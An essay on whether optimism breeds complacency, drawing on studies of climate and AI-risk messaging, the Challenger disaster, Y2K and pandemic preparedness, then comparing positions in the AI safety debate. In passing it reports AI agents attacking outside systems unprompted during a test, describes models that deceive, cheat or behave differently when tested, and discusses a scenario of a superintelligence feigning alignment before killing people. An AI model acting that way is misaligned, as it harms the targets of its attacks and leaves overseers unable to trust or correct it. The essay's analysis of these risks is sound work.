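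This is the best direct evidence here that optimism can lead to complacency, though the news was about a problem that was already getting smaller. The comparison is also with the pessimistic message, so some of the difference may come from that message motivating people. In a separate survey of 574 people, Hornsey and Fielding found that those who felt worse about climate change were more motivated and more likely to think action would help. Hope had a much weaker relationship with both.

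Whether hope or doubt goes with action depends on what people are hopeful or doubtful about. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a survey in which people were more willing to sign petitions, contact officials and support climate policies if they believed "humanity will rise to the occasion" or doubted that others would do their part. People were less willing if they thought nature would take care of the problem or that humans could not affect the climate at all. It is unclear whether these last two beliefs cause the unwillingness or result from it, because someone who doesn't want to act may adopt either one as an excuse.

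The largest experiment found that the effect of a gloomy message depended on what people could do about it. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Stirring up negative emotions increased the sharing of climate information the most, by 12.1%. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased support for climate policies the most, by 2.6%. People could also do a tedious online task to have real trees planted, but none of the interventions got them to do more of it, and several got them to do less. So a frightening message may get people to share information without getting them to do anything that takes effort.

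### Does confidence help people succeed?

Optimism might still be useful if it helped people do difficult things well. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, tested this by giving people a practice test and then telling them, at random, that they would probably do well or badly on the real one. In one version, 102 people guessed strangers' ages from photographs, and in another, 203 people took a mathematics test. Other participants, who knew about the trick, predicted the scores and could win money for accuracy.

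| Test | Average score, high expectations | Average score, low expectations | Actual gap | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 42.7% | 39.4% | 3.3 points | 14.2 points |
| Mathematics | 45.3% | 44.0% | 1.3 points | 12.4 points |

Neither actual gap was statistically significant. The experiments were too small to rule out a real benefit of up to eight or nine points, but the predicted gaps were larger than that. A new group of predictors who knew exactly how confident the test-takers had become made much the same mistake, so overestimating that confidence does not fully explain the error.

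In a later experiment, Tenney and colleagues found that optimism did make people persist longer, though it still improved their results less than others expected. Persistence may matter more in safety research, where a problem can take years, than in a ten-question test. But it helps only if the approach is good. People whom Tenney and colleagues asked how optimistic somebody should be recommended more optimism for carrying out a decision than for making one, which is roughly Crawford's advice to forecast soberly and work with determination.

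The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen distinguishes expecting a good outcome from daydreaming about it. In 1991 she and Thomas Wadden reported on 25 women in a weight-loss programme. After a year, the women who had expected to succeed had lost about 12 kilograms more than those who had not. But those with the most positive daydreams about their future figures lost about 11 kilograms less than those who pictured more difficulty. Oettingen and Doris Mayer later found a similar pattern among German graduates looking for work. Those who expected to find a good job did better, while those who often fantasised about one sent out fewer applications and received fewer offers.

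People's expectations partly reflect what they know about their own abilities, so these studies can't show that expecting success caused it. The evidence on daydreams is stronger, because Oettingen and Heather Barry Kappes also randomly assigned some people to indulge in positive fantasies, and found that this left them with less energy. Oettingen's remedy is to imagine the good outcome and then the main obstacle to it. In her experiments, this made people try harder if they had good reason to expect success and give up sooner if they didn't.

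### Hopeful and alarming messages about AI

Experiments with messages about AI risk have also found small effects. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an Oxford master's project with 1,200 Americans. Three groups each read a different article explaining how AI could cause a catastrophe, and a fourth read nothing. One article focused on the danger, one emphasised promising ways to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of those who read nothing. The frightening article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other two did.

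All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator, with no significant difference between them. So the hopeful article did not make people complacent about regulation, perhaps because its good news was about the cement. Its readers were more inclined to think regulation would work. Johanna advises caution because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the writing could explain the results.

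In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran a larger experiment about jobs rather than catastrophe (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). The 11,418 participants, in the United States, Germany and Italy, saw either an invented politician's statement about AI and automation or no statement. Among those who saw no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table gives the difference each statement made, in percentage points.

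| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement convinced people that somebody should act but did not make them more willing to act themselves. The optimistic statement reduced both that belief and their own willingness to act, which fits the claim that optimism makes people complacent. But the balanced statement reduced petition signing just as much, so optimism can't be the whole explanation. Signing was also an imperfect measure of concern, since people could choose between a petition in favour of AI, one against it and one in between.

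About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, and about 3% did. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the statements no longer affected their views on policy.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a similar pattern for regulation. In a sample of 2,142 Americans, the researchers told some people that AI saves energy, told others that it wastes energy, and told the rest nothing. Hearing that AI wastes energy raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 5.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Hearing that it saves energy lowered support by 4.2 points, but this result was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

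Alarm about one danger could also make people neglect another. Critics often say that warnings about extinction distract from present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe raised readers' ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which worried people more than catastrophe did throughout. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this leaves open whether such warnings divert funding and regulators' attention, which are much more limited than an individual's capacity to worry.

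Warnings of extinction may be a poor way to recruit the public, though. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of messages about AI and asked which would be most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition. Of six themes, messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to an unprecedented disaster, but they didn't test these explanations. Participants only chose between messages, so the test didn't measure whether they would act. In the focus groups, even people who worried about their jobs rarely thought of political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

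### How a good record shrinks the margin

Optimism in these experiments came from a few paragraphs of text. In organisations, it more often comes from repeated success. The best-known account of this is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan.

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in sections, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings, though their design allowed for no erosion. They investigated, calculated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal, and noted that a second ring sat behind it, so they judged the joint safe to fly. When later flights came back with more damage, they explained that too and accepted slightly more damage. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

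On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching Challenger below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next day, killing all seven people on board.

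Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed the rules and believed that the joint was safe, although many people assumed they had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. Their belief in the joint's safety had developed in small steps over five years of analysis. They also misread the record. The charts they discussed that evening covered only flights with damaged rings, and the damage had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission on the accident later added the undamaged flights. Rings had suffered heat damage on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four of the colder flights.

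Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's 25th, and the previous 24 had all returned safely. That record was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. The record ruled out a risk of one in five, but barely helped distinguish between the two estimates. The shuttle eventually flew 135 times, and two flights ended in disaster. Before the second disaster, in 2003, managers had grown used to foam hitting the shuttle during launch.

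A case study of a disaster can't show how often organisations accept small anomalies and come to no harm, but experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley suggest that people commonly mistake a lucky escape for a success. They asked students, NASA employees and contractors to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. When the mission escaped failure by luck, people rated the manager nearly as highly as when nothing had gone wrong, and far more highly than when the same decisions ended in failure. People who make this mistake have little reason to restore the missing safety margin.

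### Organisations that try to stay worried

Some organisations work hard to prevent complacency. In the 1980s researchers at Berkeley began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants that had few accidents despite many opportunities for them. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described one habit of these organisations as a "preoccupation with failure", which meant treating every small error as a sign that something larger might be wrong. The psychologist James Reason called this attitude "chronic unease".

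In one often-told case, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found it. The next day they held a ceremony to commend the sailor. Punishing him for the mistake would have taught everyone else to keep quiet.

Each worry of this sort leads to something people can do, such as searching the deck, so the unease doesn't paralyse them as some pessimism does. People can feel it and still be confident that a careful crew can operate safely. It is harder to say whether it explains the good safety records, because the researchers picked organisations that already seemed safe, and these also had generous budgets and plenty of practice at the same tasks. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan looked at the American military's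 nuclear command, one of the most careful organisations, and found a series of dangerous near misses. A developer releasing a new kind of AI system has had less practice than a carrier crew, and may not recognise a hazard equivalent to a lost tool on the deck.

### When prevention looks like a false alarm

People find it hard to stay uneasy about a risk, partly because successful prevention leaves nothing to see. The standard example is the year 2000 problem. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent several years correcting them, and the US Department of Commerce put the cost at about $100 billion for the United States alone. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

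A quiet New Year's Day could not by itself show that the Y2K threat had been imaginary. Someone might have thought beforehand that the threat was equally likely to be serious or imaginary, and that if it was serious, the repairs had a nine in ten chance of preventing disaster. After a quiet day, they should lower the chance that it was serious only from 50% to 47%. To learn more, they would have to look at systems that nobody had repaired.

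Some computer systems failed before 2000. In the late 1990s, a Michigan grocer's tills crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Repairs did not prevent every failure. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave about 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

But countries such as Italy and Russia had done much less than the United States and Britain, and they had few serious problems either. The same was true of many small businesses. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that most of the spending had been unnecessary, and that waiting to repair whatever broke would have been cheaper. Defenders of the effort reply that the late starters depended less on computers and used imported software and methods that others had already corrected. Both sides are probably right about different systems. Waiting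 for a failure makes sense for a program that prints invoices, but not for one that controls a chemical plant, and in 1998 managers often didn't know which of their programs could safely be left to fail.

### Warnings about pandemics

The year 2000 problem at least shows that people can act on a forecast of disaster. Experts warned about pandemics for much longer, with less effect. The US government published a national strategy for pandemic influenza in 2005. During the swine flu outbreak of 2009 it handed out about 85 million respirator masks from its stockpile, most of which it didn't replace. The World Health Organization and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which in September 2019, three months before Covid appeared, warned of a fast-moving respiratory disease and complained of "a cycle of panic and neglect".

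Governments continued to neglect pandemic preparedness even after covid. In 2021 a panel advising the G20 countries called for at least $15 billion a year in extra international spending on it. The fund that governments created in response began with about $2 billion in total. Also in 2021, the White House proposed a $65 billion preparedness programme, but Congress paid for little of it. Countries adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but postponed the hardest part, on sharing samples of germs and the vaccines made from them. That August the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that arrived first in 2020. The department said these vaccines were not effective enough, but most vaccine researchers disagreed.

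Incentives explain this better than optimism does, since many of the officials who neglected to prepare had read the warnings and believed them. A company that ignored the year 2000 problem would have damaged its own business on a known date that nobody could postpone. Nobody knows when a pandemic will come, and a government that prepares for one pays now for a benefit that may come under its successors. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra studied American natural disasters and found that voters rewarded politicians for spending on relief but not on preparedness, although a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

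Some warnings did lead to action. South Korea had 38 deaths from the respiratory disease MERS in 2015, and afterwards changed its law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. This helped it test widely for covid within weeks. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, governments and charities founded an organisation to develop vaccines against likely threats, and it was already funding relevant research when covid arrived. In both cases a recent outbreak had frightened people, and there was something specific to do while they still remembered it.

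### The people who decide about AI

A few thousand engineers, executives and officials make most of the important decisions about AI. Unlike typical survey participants, they already have detailed opinions, so a short text may not change what they expect. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gave AI researchers and engineers one of four readings, including a sober case for concern, a vivid scenario and an ordinary news story. Their views did not change significantly. Only 87 people completed this part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so Field could have detected only a large difference between the groups.

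Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, found something similar at Harvard, where 89 people answered the same questions before and after an event about a book that argues superhuman AI would kill everyone. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, a fifth lowered their estimate and none raised it. The audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and Soares is a co-author of the book, so the results are weak evidence about experts in general.

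For most of the public, acting on a risk means signing something or writing to a politician, and the experiments suggest that few will do it. An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe can report it as part of the job, and an executive can delay a release with a single decision, so neither needs a stirring message to feel that they can make a difference. But they may lose money or their lead over a rival if they delay, and no experiment on petitions includes losses like these.

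The engineers and managers Vaughan studied are a closer comparison for AI companies, though these companies can observe their systems far more often than NASA could in 24 flights. Her account also suggests that making people more cheerful or more afraid may matter less than who can waive a written limit. After gas burned through an O-ring on a 1985 flight, NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches. The manager responsible for the boosters then waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last.

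## Optimists, pessimists and the charge of complacency in the AI debate

In the second half of 2026, the leading AI companies argued over whether to accept limits that their own managers could not waive. What people think of such limits depends largely on how capable they expect AI to become, how likely they think it is to do great harm without a special effort to prevent it, and what they think should be done. People can combine these views in ways that the labels "optimist" and "pessimist" don't capture. Someone who expects little from AI may still want strict rules for it, while someone who expects it to outthink everyone soon may want hardly any.

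Marc Andreessen and David Sacks see campaigns for safety as a greater danger than AI itself. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will take over, as does the psychologist Steven Pinker. Dario Amodei and the AI Futures Project expect both great benefits and serious danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI expect disaster.

| Who | How capable will AI become? | Harm without special effort | What to do |
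|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, Sacks | Very, but still a tool | Small next to the cost of delay | Build quickly, with few new rules |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | As important as the industrial revolution, over decades | Serious, mostly through misuse and fragile systems | Make society more resilient |
| Pinker | Good at some problems, bad at others | Real, but extinction is far-fetched | Careful engineering and independent oversight |
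| Amodei | Better than Nobel prize winners within a few years | Serious, but people can make it very small | Slow down enough for safety to keep up |
| AI Futures Project | Superintelligent, soon unless people delay it | High | A verified slowdown until 2040 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligent | Nearly certain extinction | An international ban |

### Safety campaigns as the main danger

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen argued that AI is a program that people own and control, with no more desire to kill anyone than a toaster has. He expected it to speed up science and give every child a patient tutor, and he thought the greatest risk was that China would get ahead. If he is right, delaying AI leads to avoidable deaths, much as delaying a good drug does. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form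 of murder", and said that a long campaign to demoralise people had used names such as "existential risk" and "tech ethics".

Sacks has argued more from evidence. In August 2025 he wrote that the predictions of doom had been wrong. They assumed, he said, that one company's model would begin to improve itself and leave the rest far behind, but the leading models had stayed close in performance. That October, replying to the talk in which Jack Clark described his fear of AI, he accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulations that suited it.

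Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video software company, raised a different problem when Amodei published his plan for legislation in November 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The worry is reasonable, because an official who can block a model for being dangerous may be tempted to block one for criticising the government.

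The accusation of bad faith is easier to answer. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) points out that researchers with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, and that the heads of those companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect. But sincere warnings can still lead to rules that protect large firms, as in Crawford's "bootleggers and Baptists" coalitions, where the bootleggers profit however honest the Baptists are. Whether Amodei's plan would do this depends on whom it binds. It covers only companies at or near the frontier, so most of Anthropic's smaller competitors would be exempt, at least until they caught up.

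The comparison with toasters now looks weak. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and the owners of those systems had the same problem whether or not the agents "wanted" anything. Sacks's forecast has held up better, as Amodei himself says that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a close race is less reassuring than Sacks suggested, because any company that stops to fix a problem loses ground.

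### Doubts about catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", like electricity. They expect its effects to be huge but slow to arrive, because hospitals, courts and businesses take a long time to change how they work. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that what a system can do depends on what people connect it to, however clever it is.

The optimists believe governments spend far too little on preparing for pandemics and large cyberattacks, and they think Amodei's fear that agents could take over the internet at least deserves study. But they would rather repair insecure software than rely on controlling a few companies' models, since attackers will eventually get hold of capable models. These repairs would also help against ordinary criminals.

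Repairs take time, however. The economist Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argues that AI research used to be slow enough that people had months between models to test the latest one and strengthen their defences. If AI automates that research, the gap could shrink to days. Hammond noted that a straight-line forecast implied a new frontier model almost every day by January 2027. Public releases are far less frequent than that. Even Google, which has been unusually quick, released four in about five weeks this autumn. But Hammond also expected companies to keep most new models private by then, so outsiders can't fully check his forecast. If he is even partly right, Narayanan and Kapoor have a reason to want a slower pace, which would give people more time to make repairs.

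Others object that talk of extinction distracts from more ordinary problems. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, warns in Prospect that rules built around "a future fantasy" would leave today's technology ungoverned. Korman (2026) argues in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that AI companies' fixation on a godlike machine is making their everyday security worse. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no such distraction among the public, but that finding may not apply to security teams, whose time is limited.

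Pinker's dispute with the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander began in September 2026, when Alexander challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that debates reward clever put-downs, and set out his arguments in writing. He thinks any mind is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. So he doesn't expect more intelligence to lead to omniscience, and he thinks AI doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate.

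He had complained earlier, in remarks posted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), that these scenarios depend on one dubious assumption after another. A scenario with many steps can be unlikely even when each step is likely. If there are six steps, each 70% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario is only 12% likely.

Alexander replied that he doesn't need a theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at practically everything and that he expects GPT-9 to be better still, so at some point the models will pass us. He mentioned a joke paper which argued that machines could never be larger than humans, because size has several dimensions and every object is big in some ways and small in others. Yet a cruise ship is clearly larger than a person. He also listed occasions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 when Pinker doubted that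 AI would improve much, shortly before it did.

This is a good reason to distrust Pinker's forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but it bears less on whether a very capable AI would try to harm people, which is a separate step in the argument. The multiplying doubts apply to only one route to disaster at a time. Five independent routes with a 5% chance each would together give a 23% chance of disaster. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many routes there are, and whether the same precautions would block several of them.

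Alexander and Pinker are much closer on policy. Robbins (2026) notes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* that both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned. In his second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) says that Alexander has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three, and dismisses such numbers as "moods with decimal points".

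### Great benefits and serious danger

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that asking whether the benefits of AI are worth the risk is the wrong way to start, because the risk isn't fixed. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". Whether a terrorist can get help from a model depends on its safeguards, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks people can make the risks very small if they make the right choices, which is conditional optimism of the kind Romer described.

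In 2023, Amodei opposed slowing AI development because he could not see how anyone would use the extra time. Models were then so simple that studying them to make later ones safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models can now deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can learn from studying them. Amodei believes an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the danger.

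Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), an AI blogger who is much more worried than Amodei, replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He grants that careful work solves most safety problems in today's systems, but doubts that it will be enough for systems much cleverer than their makers. He adds that Amodei has to believe it will, since otherwise Anthropic would have no excuse for building them. Having a motive doesn't make Amodei wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence, which is hard to get for systems that don't exist yet.

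Anthropic's strategy also has a tension, which Amodei admits. The company tries to set an example that others will copy, and it has more influence when it is in the lead, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped write. Its latest proposal, *AI 2040*, would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified agreement between the United States and China. According to Axios' *First look*, companies would have to disclose everything about their systems except the weights, so that outsiders could check their work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that its members were "not exactly de-growthers". They expect AI to create enormous wealth, and want to slow its development so that people survive to benefit from it.

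The obvious objection to the plan is that it won't be carried out. Semafor's writer thought it read like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo answers that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, suggests that the race to build superintelligence may be more like a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate. People often treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, a country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither hurries.

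Suppose a country values leading the world at 1, a shared world at 0.75, a world its rival leads at 0.5, and extinction at 0.

| | The rival races | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Race, and get there first | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Hold back | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.75 ≈ 0.68 |

The country should race if its rival races and hold back if its rival holds back, so an agreement could last without much punishment for cheating, as long as each side could see what the other was doing. But a government that thinks racing carries only a 2% risk values racing at 0.98, and it will race whatever anyone else does. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem. A treaty therefore depends on persuading governments that the danger is real, which inspections can't do.

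### Expecting disaster

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with slightly odd goals would have many uses for the world's resources and none for human beings. Developers adjust billions of numbers in an AI until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it, and the resulting goals may match the intended ones only under the conditions of training. Evolution similarly gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners that provide none. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a superintelligence would win, but they compare the situation to a beginner playing a chess champion, who can expect to lose without being able to predict the moves.

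Their forecast applies only if somebody builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and they want a treaty to prevent that.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that this is a vague argument about incentives that has been mistaken for a proof. In his experience, neat theories about how AI will behave usually turn out to be wrong. This one assumes that an AI pursues a single narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and that later training brings some of these forward. He accepts a milder version of the argument, that models behave strangely for many reasons and some of this strangeness could be both persistent and destructive.

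A few months after publishing that essay, Amodei described OpenAI's swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. That sounds rather like the single-minded machine he had doubted, but the agents were devoted to passing a test, and one incident isn't enough to predict what goals most future systems will have.

### Can people learn from the first failure?

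Engineers made railways, drugs and electrical goods safer by studying accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this won't work for superintelligence. They divide the future into the time before an AI is capable of overpowering humanity and the time after. Developers can learn only in the first period, so the first system powerful enough to kill everyone has to be safe at the first attempt, even though it differs from all the systems they practised on. They compare this system to a space probe, which engineers can test as much as they like on the ground but can't repair once it is in space, and careful teams have lost many probes this way.

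A dishonest AI would make matters worse, because its early good behaviour would mislead people. In one ending of *AI 2027*, which Pinker quotes, a superintelligence behaves well until people believe they have solved alignment, then kills almost everyone in 2030.

One reply is that smaller failures will come first. The attacks in July did little damage, but they alarmed the whole industry, and OpenAI later paused the training of its most capable models to work on safety. Another reply is that there may be no sharp line between before and after. If capability rises gradually and many systems exist at each level, people can use trusted ones to watch the others. The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak hopes for something like this, but Mowshowitz reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that Barak also thinks people will lose control if development continues on its present course.

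Suppose that a powerful AI could have five kinds of fatal flaw, and that each has a 90% chance of showing up in a weaker system, where developers fix it. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If each has a 99% chance of showing up early, the chance falls to about 5%. So the argument can be true even if people learn a great deal from early failures, because they may still miss something. The important question is how many of the dangerous flaws are visible in weaker models.

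AI developers may miss signs of danger or misread them. Amodei concedes that a problem can arise in training and not appear in tests, because models are known to behave differently in different circumstances. Developers can also overlook a visible failure. According to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, OpenAI learned what its agents had done only when one of the victims, the AI company Hugging Face, told it. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments on space missions suggest that people may also treat a lucky escape as a success.

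None of this shows that the first failure will be impossible to recover from, but it is a good reason to change models in small steps. More of what developers have learned will still apply to a new model if it is similar to the last one.

### Crawford's plea to the optimists

Crawford wrote *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* in 2023, soon after ChatGPT brought the subject into the news. He saw people dividing into two camps. One dwelt on the dangers, ignored or played down the benefits, and wanted progress to slow or stop. The other dismissed the risks. He wrote mainly for people tempted to join the second camp because they disliked the first.

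He asks these readers to imagine what they would think of AI if there were no political fight about it. He believes they would see that it obviously has risks. They needn't accept any theory about machines with their own goals, because if AI runs aircraft, power stations and financial markets, an ordinary software bug could cause a disaster. The sensible response is to admit the risks, help to find them, and plan how to deal with them.

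His plan begins with two questions: how to develop safe AI, which concerns the finished product, and how to develop AI safely, which concerns the work of making it. The difference turned out to matter because OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, when a rule that covered only products on sale would not have applied.

In The Roots of Progress, Crawford also calls safety "the only politically viable path". He warns that a worried public will adopt someone else's plan if enthusiasts don't offer one, and argues that people who deny obvious risks lose credibility. He hoped that AI would follow the example of self-driving cars, which American regulators allowed companies to develop and introduce cautiously.

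Events since 2023 support this only in part. Amodei observed early in 2026 that politics had swung the other way, with the opportunities of AI driving many decisions and some policymakers denying that it had any risks. So dismissing the risks worked quite well for a couple of years. The mood changed within weeks in September, after a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was soon drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of 20 years. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban. Congress has passed neither. But Crawford warned of measures like these, and an industry that had spent two years denying the problem would be badly placed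 to argue for something milder.

### What if no remedy is ready in time?

Crawford wants people to look for ways to make technology safer, and not to bring up risks in order to slow progress. This approach, solutionism, is most attractive when a remedy is available. It is less clear what he would have people do if a dangerous system will be ready in two years but the remedy will take five.

Carlsmith writes that if humanity can survive only by holding AI back for a while, then anyone who rules that out is in effect saying that "our plan is to die". Mowshowitz believes this is close to the real situation. He argues that no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in control of a superintelligence, and that the companies hope to think of one along the way, perhaps with the help of AI.

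Crawford accepts temporary bans with a stated goal, which suggests an answer. Applied to AI, such a ban would mean waiting, working on the missing remedy, and saying in advance what would end the wait. This makes solutionism less distinctive, since Amodei and the AI Futures Project could agree to it, but it still excludes a pause during which nobody does the research and a race whose participants simply hope for the best.

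Carlsmith also sees dangers in waiting. An international body strong enough to enforce a pause might concentrate too much power. Democracies might hold back while dictatorships caught up. Computing power and ideas could also accumulate during the pause, so that capability jumps when the pause ends. He favours building the means to slow down, but thinks it could sometimes be right not to use them, even if some risk of misaligned AI remains.

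If a risk has no remedy, or if nobody could tell whether a proposed remedy works, people would have to choose between taking the risk and doing without the technology. Solutionism, the advice to look for solutions, doesn't help them make that choice.

### Who is complacent?

Someone who thinks AI has a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone may or may not be complacent. They are not complacent if they have reasons that evidence could overturn, change their estimate when such evidence appears, and support any precaution whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks at that estimate.

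The last condition is hard to meet. At the value of $10 million per life that Jones uses, removing a one in 1,000 risk of death is worth $10,000 to each person. Removing a one in a million risk is still worth $10 each, or about $3.4 billion for the United States. So even someone who is very confident that AI is safe may have to favour a good deal of safety research, unless they think the research is useless or harmful.

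Andreessen's 2023 writing does poorly on this test. He complained that people who predicted doom had no testable hypothesis and couldn't say what would prove them wrong. The criticism was fair, but it applies equally to him. He compared AI to a toaster and never said what an AI would have to do to change his mind. He also listed "risk management" among the names of a hostile campaign, and so avoided asking which precautions would be worth the money. But he was not complacent about everything. He took misuse of AI by criminals seriously and wanted to use AI against them, and he worried a great deal about China.

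Pinker does better. He has admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He worries about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unsupervised AI agents, and he wants careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control. Someone who neglected the risks wouldn't ask for such safeguards. He is weaker on the second condition. AI's abilities have surprised him several times, so he ought to be less sure of what it can't do next, but it is hard to tell whether he is because he won't give a probability. He may be wrong about extinction, but that alone doesn't make him complacent.

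A similar test works for defeatism. A pessimist who has weighed the evidence can say what would be grounds for hope, and supports any remedy worth trying at the odds they believe in. Yudkowsky sounded defeatist in a post on 1 April 2022, only partly a joke, in which he announced that humanity would not survive and should aim to "die with dignity". But he measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so doubling the odds counted for as much at 1 to 1,000 as at 1 to 2. Anyone who follows this rule has a reason to keep working however bad things look. He and Soares have since written a bestseller and campaigned for a treaty.

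They come closer to defeatism about technical research, which they don't expect to succeed in time. Carlsmith disagrees with people who would more or less abandon this research to campaign for restraint. Even if alignment is difficult, he thinks it is well worth trying to learn how to make AI safe.

The test also applies to some people whom nobody calls pessimists. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed the employees' letter in July, often hears that cooperation is impossible because of China or rogue companies. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) agrees that cooperation would be very hard but doesn't accept this as a reason not to try. Someone who admits that AI may kill everyone but dismisses a treaty without attempting one fits Crawford's description of a defeatist better than Yudkowsky does.

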